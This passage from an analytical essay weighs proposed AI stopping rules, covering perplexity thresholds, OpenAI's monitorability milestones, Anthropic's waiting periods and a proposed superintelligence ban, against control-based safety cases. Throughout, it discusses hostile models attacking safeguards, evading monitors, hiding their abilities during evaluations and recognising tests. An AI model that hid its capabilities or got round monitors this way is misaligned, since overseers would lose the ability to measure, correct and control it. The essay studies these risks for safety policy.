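Perplexity's most serious weakness for control is that it covers only pretraining. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from training after pretraining and from reasoning. A perplexity limit would have treated them as almost the same model, even though a control evaluation of GPT-4 would have been very weak evidence about GPT-5.2. OpenAI also hopes to build future GPT-6 models from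 one base, and all of them would share that base's score.

Other critics worry about the numbers. Toby Ord, a philosopher, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. Thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little test data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate. This objection matters less for a safety limit, where the main danger is a model that can do more than its score indicates.

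Perplexity does have advantages over training compute as a trigger for tests. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considers it better than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Perplexity would reflect a better training method even if compute stayed the same.

### Thresholds with a test attached

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, combined both kinds of rule in a proposal that, according to Anews, builds on Pachocki's essay. Developers would agree on successive capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each one. Perplexity and other evaluations would determine when a model reaches a threshold. At the first threshold, the decision to continue would depend mainly on monitorability.

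OpenAI says it chose monitorability because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. It also found GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than earlier models. This trend is a warning, but it doesn't mean monitoring Astra is inadequate. To judge that, we would need to know how often the monitors catch a determined attack, how often such attacks succeed, and how much risk OpenAI accepts.

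The proposal sensibly has developers review the evidence at capability thresholds and use it to decide whether to keep relying on control. This would work better than a capability limit alone, because developers wouldn't have to know in advance at what score control breaks down. They would only have to set the thresholds close enough together that the evidence is unlikely to stop supporting the safety case before the next one.

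However, Pachocki's proposal lacks essential details. He wants developers to reach a "concrete milestone" in monitoring before they cross the first limit, and gives a successor to chain-of-thought monitors (which read a model's written reasoning) as an example. According to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. If developers don't settle these details until a model is about to cross the limit, they will be under pressure to choose a milestone they have already reached.

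A monitorability test alone could also let an unsafe model through. Suppose monitors must catch at least half of all attacks. A model with an attack success rate of 2.6 percent would pass with a deployment risk of 4.9 percent, but so would a model with a success rate of 20 percent and a risk of 29 percent. Developers therefore have to include an attack success rate in the milestone or raise the required catch rate with each threshold.

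Altman and Brockman also want limits on how much smarter than people AI becomes, even if developers align it perfectly. OpenAI says that something vastly beyond our understanding "may also be beyond our control". These limits could move as safety techniques and human abilities improve, which would make them closer to a rule about evidence than to a permanent ceiling.

### Blocking and waiting

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and the pace of AI development. Infocom reports that the last principle would allow a model's training or deployment to be blocked if its capabilities passed certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards.

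Like OpenAI's proposal, this combines a capability threshold with evidence about safeguards. But Amodei wants legislation that would let someone other than the developer block a model. In a control-based safety case, "matching" should mean that the attack success rate and the catch rate still meet the risk limit when the stronger model attacks. A developer could install many new safeguards without meeting that limit.

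Amodei also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve future ones. Anthropic will start with 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. This matters for control because a hostile model working on its successor has valuable targets and many chances to reach them. Waiting gives evaluators time to test the finished model before it gets those chances, so they can extrapolate less.

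Two weeks may be enough to repeat an existing evaluation but is unlikely to be enough for a new one. AISI took five months to build its hardest hacking test and Apollo's assessment of OpenAI will take four, so even 90 days would be too short for either.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, calls the proposed waiting periods "too fast" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026). He thinks the industry could still get dangerously close to full self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI supports his worry. If the odds of a successful attack previously rose by a factor of 1.9 between tests, progress at twice the speed would raise them by a factor of 3.6. The developer in the running example can tolerate at most a factor of 2.2, so it would have to test about twice as often.

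Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and The Straits Times reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. This stopping rule is based on evidence, but it is loose because Anthropic decides what counts as satisfactory. The company says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. We don't know how serious the issues were, so we can't tell from the number how much safer the systems became.

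Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, reject judging models case by case. They argue that nobody knows how to determine a model's future dangers reliably, so the process could end up giving dangerous work "a stamp of approval". Much of the dispute about case-by-case rules is about who has the burden of proof. The objection is good against a rule that lets developers continue until somebody proves a model dangerous, but much weaker against one that makes them stop until they have shown it is safe, because a developer that can't determine the danger then can't continue.

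### A ban

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set rules. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

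This ban sets a fixed capability level above which developers can't rely on a control-based safety case, whatever the evidence. A score of 0 in 3,000,000 would be as irrelevant as 3 in 300. The ban makes sense if control evidence is worthless above that level, as it would be if no red team could find the model's best attacks. But it would also rule out any future form of evidence that did work there, whereas Altman and Brockman's limits could change.

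The definition includes systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. This addresses part of the elicitation gap, because a developer couldn't escape the ban by testing a model that refuses or has poor tools. But the developer would still have to find out what the model could do after modification, which could be hard if the model hides its ability.

The ban on broadly superhuman systems could also apply too late, after control measures have stopped working. A model might be skilled enough at hacking to defeat every safeguard while remaining worse than people at many other tasks. The ban would then cover it only if it could disempower humanity, and there is no agreed test for that.

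Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that support for the bill was unclear when its sponsors announced it. Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI development, which he calls infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but doesn't say in that passage what evidence would persuade it.

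### Problems with any stopping rule

A general capability index can hide a large gain in one dangerous skill. Suppose an index averages ten skills, and a new model gains 50 points in hacking while its other scores stay the same. The index rises by only five points, so a threshold ten points away doesn't trigger, even though the model may now be able to defeat its safeguards. Developers can address this with a separate threshold for each dangerous skill. The general index is still worth keeping as a second trigger, because the separate thresholds don't cover skills that nobody has thought to test.

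A forum post called *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* goes further, arguing that two popular measures, Epoch's capability index and METR's time horizons, don't measure AI capability. They are essentially the same graph with a different vertical scale. This is a bigger problem for buffers than for thresholds, because a threshold only needs the measure to rank models correctly, while a buffer assumes that a given distance means the same amount of extra ability everywhere on the scale.

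A stopping rule may also trigger too late if the model hides its ability. Suppose the developer wants to stop at a true capability of 60 points, but its evaluators bring out only 80 percent of what the model can do. They will measure 60 when the true capability is 75, so the developer should stop when the measured score reaches 48. It can make this correction only if it knows what percentage its evaluators bring out, and it may have no way to find out if the model recognises its tests.

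Perplexity is harder for a model to fake than results on tests of specific skills. Pretraining pushes a model directly towards better predictions, so a model that predicted badly on purpose would be working against its own training. A developer could use perplexity as one trigger for no longer relying on the control-based safety case, and add specific tests for skills that perplexity doesn't capture. Even then, a model that learned a new attack after pretraining and hid it during the tests would set off neither trigger.

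Stopping alone also puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real disadvantage, and that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. This doesn't change the risk estimate, so a deployment with an 11.5 percent risk still exceeds a 10 percent limit. But if other developers take more risks as a result, stopping alone might not make the world safer.

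Suppose three developers each run a separate deployment, with a 5 percent chance of serious harm from the most careful and 10 percent from each of the others. The chance that at least one causes the harm is about 23 percent. If the careful developer stops and the others don't change, the chance falls to 19 percent. But if the others take over its customers and become less careful, a small increase in each one's risk, from 10 to about 12.3 percent, would be enough to cancel the benefit in this example.

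Shared rules would reduce the problem, and both OpenAI and Anthropic want them. Sanders and Casar's bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. Still, Anthropic's delay shows that a developer can accept some disadvantage without waiting for an agreement. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI is sceptical of the company's wider commitment, and points out that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported contained none of the sensible measures in Amodei's essay.

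### What would have to replace control

If the developer can no longer show that its safeguards would stop a hostile model, it has to show that the model isn't hostile or can't do harm.

Anthropic's 2024 formula, P(misaligned) × P(catastrophe | misaligned), can be used to estimate how strong the evidence about the model's aims must be. If control evidence is worthless, the second term could be 1, so meeting a 0.1 percent limit would require P(misaligned) to be no higher than 0.1 percent. If control still limits the second term to 4.9 percent, the risk calculated earlier for the proxy, P(misaligned) could be about 2 percent. Weak control evidence is therefore still useful, because the other evidence only has to support a limit on P(misaligned) that is about twenty times higher.

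Even 2 percent would be hard to show. By the rule of three, a developer relying only on its track record would need about 150 independently trained models, all known to be aligned. No developer has trained that many frontier models, and nobody can yet establish that even one is aligned. GPT-6.1 Astra's poor results also show that a model can do poorly even when its predecessor did well.

The developer would need more direct evidence about the model. It could examine whether training ever rewarded the model for undermining its safeguards, as Apollo plans to do at OpenAI. It could also read the model's internal activity for signs of deception, or run alignment tests that the model can't tell from real use. All of these methods exist in some form, but none is reliable enough to support a safety case for a model that could cause a catastrophe.

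The Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to degrade further, and models to become more aware of when developers are testing or training them. He thinks AI will help with monitoring and alignment research, but probably not fast enough to keep up with the fastest pretraining progress he considers possible. He says AI could help produce fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

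A better monitor, such as the successor to chain-of-thought monitors that Pachocki hopes for, would make control evidence usable again for stronger models. The developer would have to repeat the control evaluation with the new monitor and a red team that knows about it. Even with a better monitor, the red team would still have to be strong enough to represent the model.

Withholding access is the easiest available alternative, since engineers can inspect a restriction more easily than a model's aims. But a model can also cause harm through people who read its answers and act on them, and the gap in OpenAI's network restrictions in September shows that a restriction can fail by accident. A model that can't use the internet, run code or influence its successors would also be much less useful, so developers would have a strong incentive to loosen the restrictions.

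Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move from control to arguments based on trustworthiness as models improved. This plan assumes the evidence of trustworthiness is ready by the time control fails. If control evidence and alignment tests both weaken as models get stronger, there could be a period when neither is good enough. During that period, a developer could justify only very restricted uses of its strongest models, and if it couldn't show that the restrictions held, it would have no safety case for training them further.
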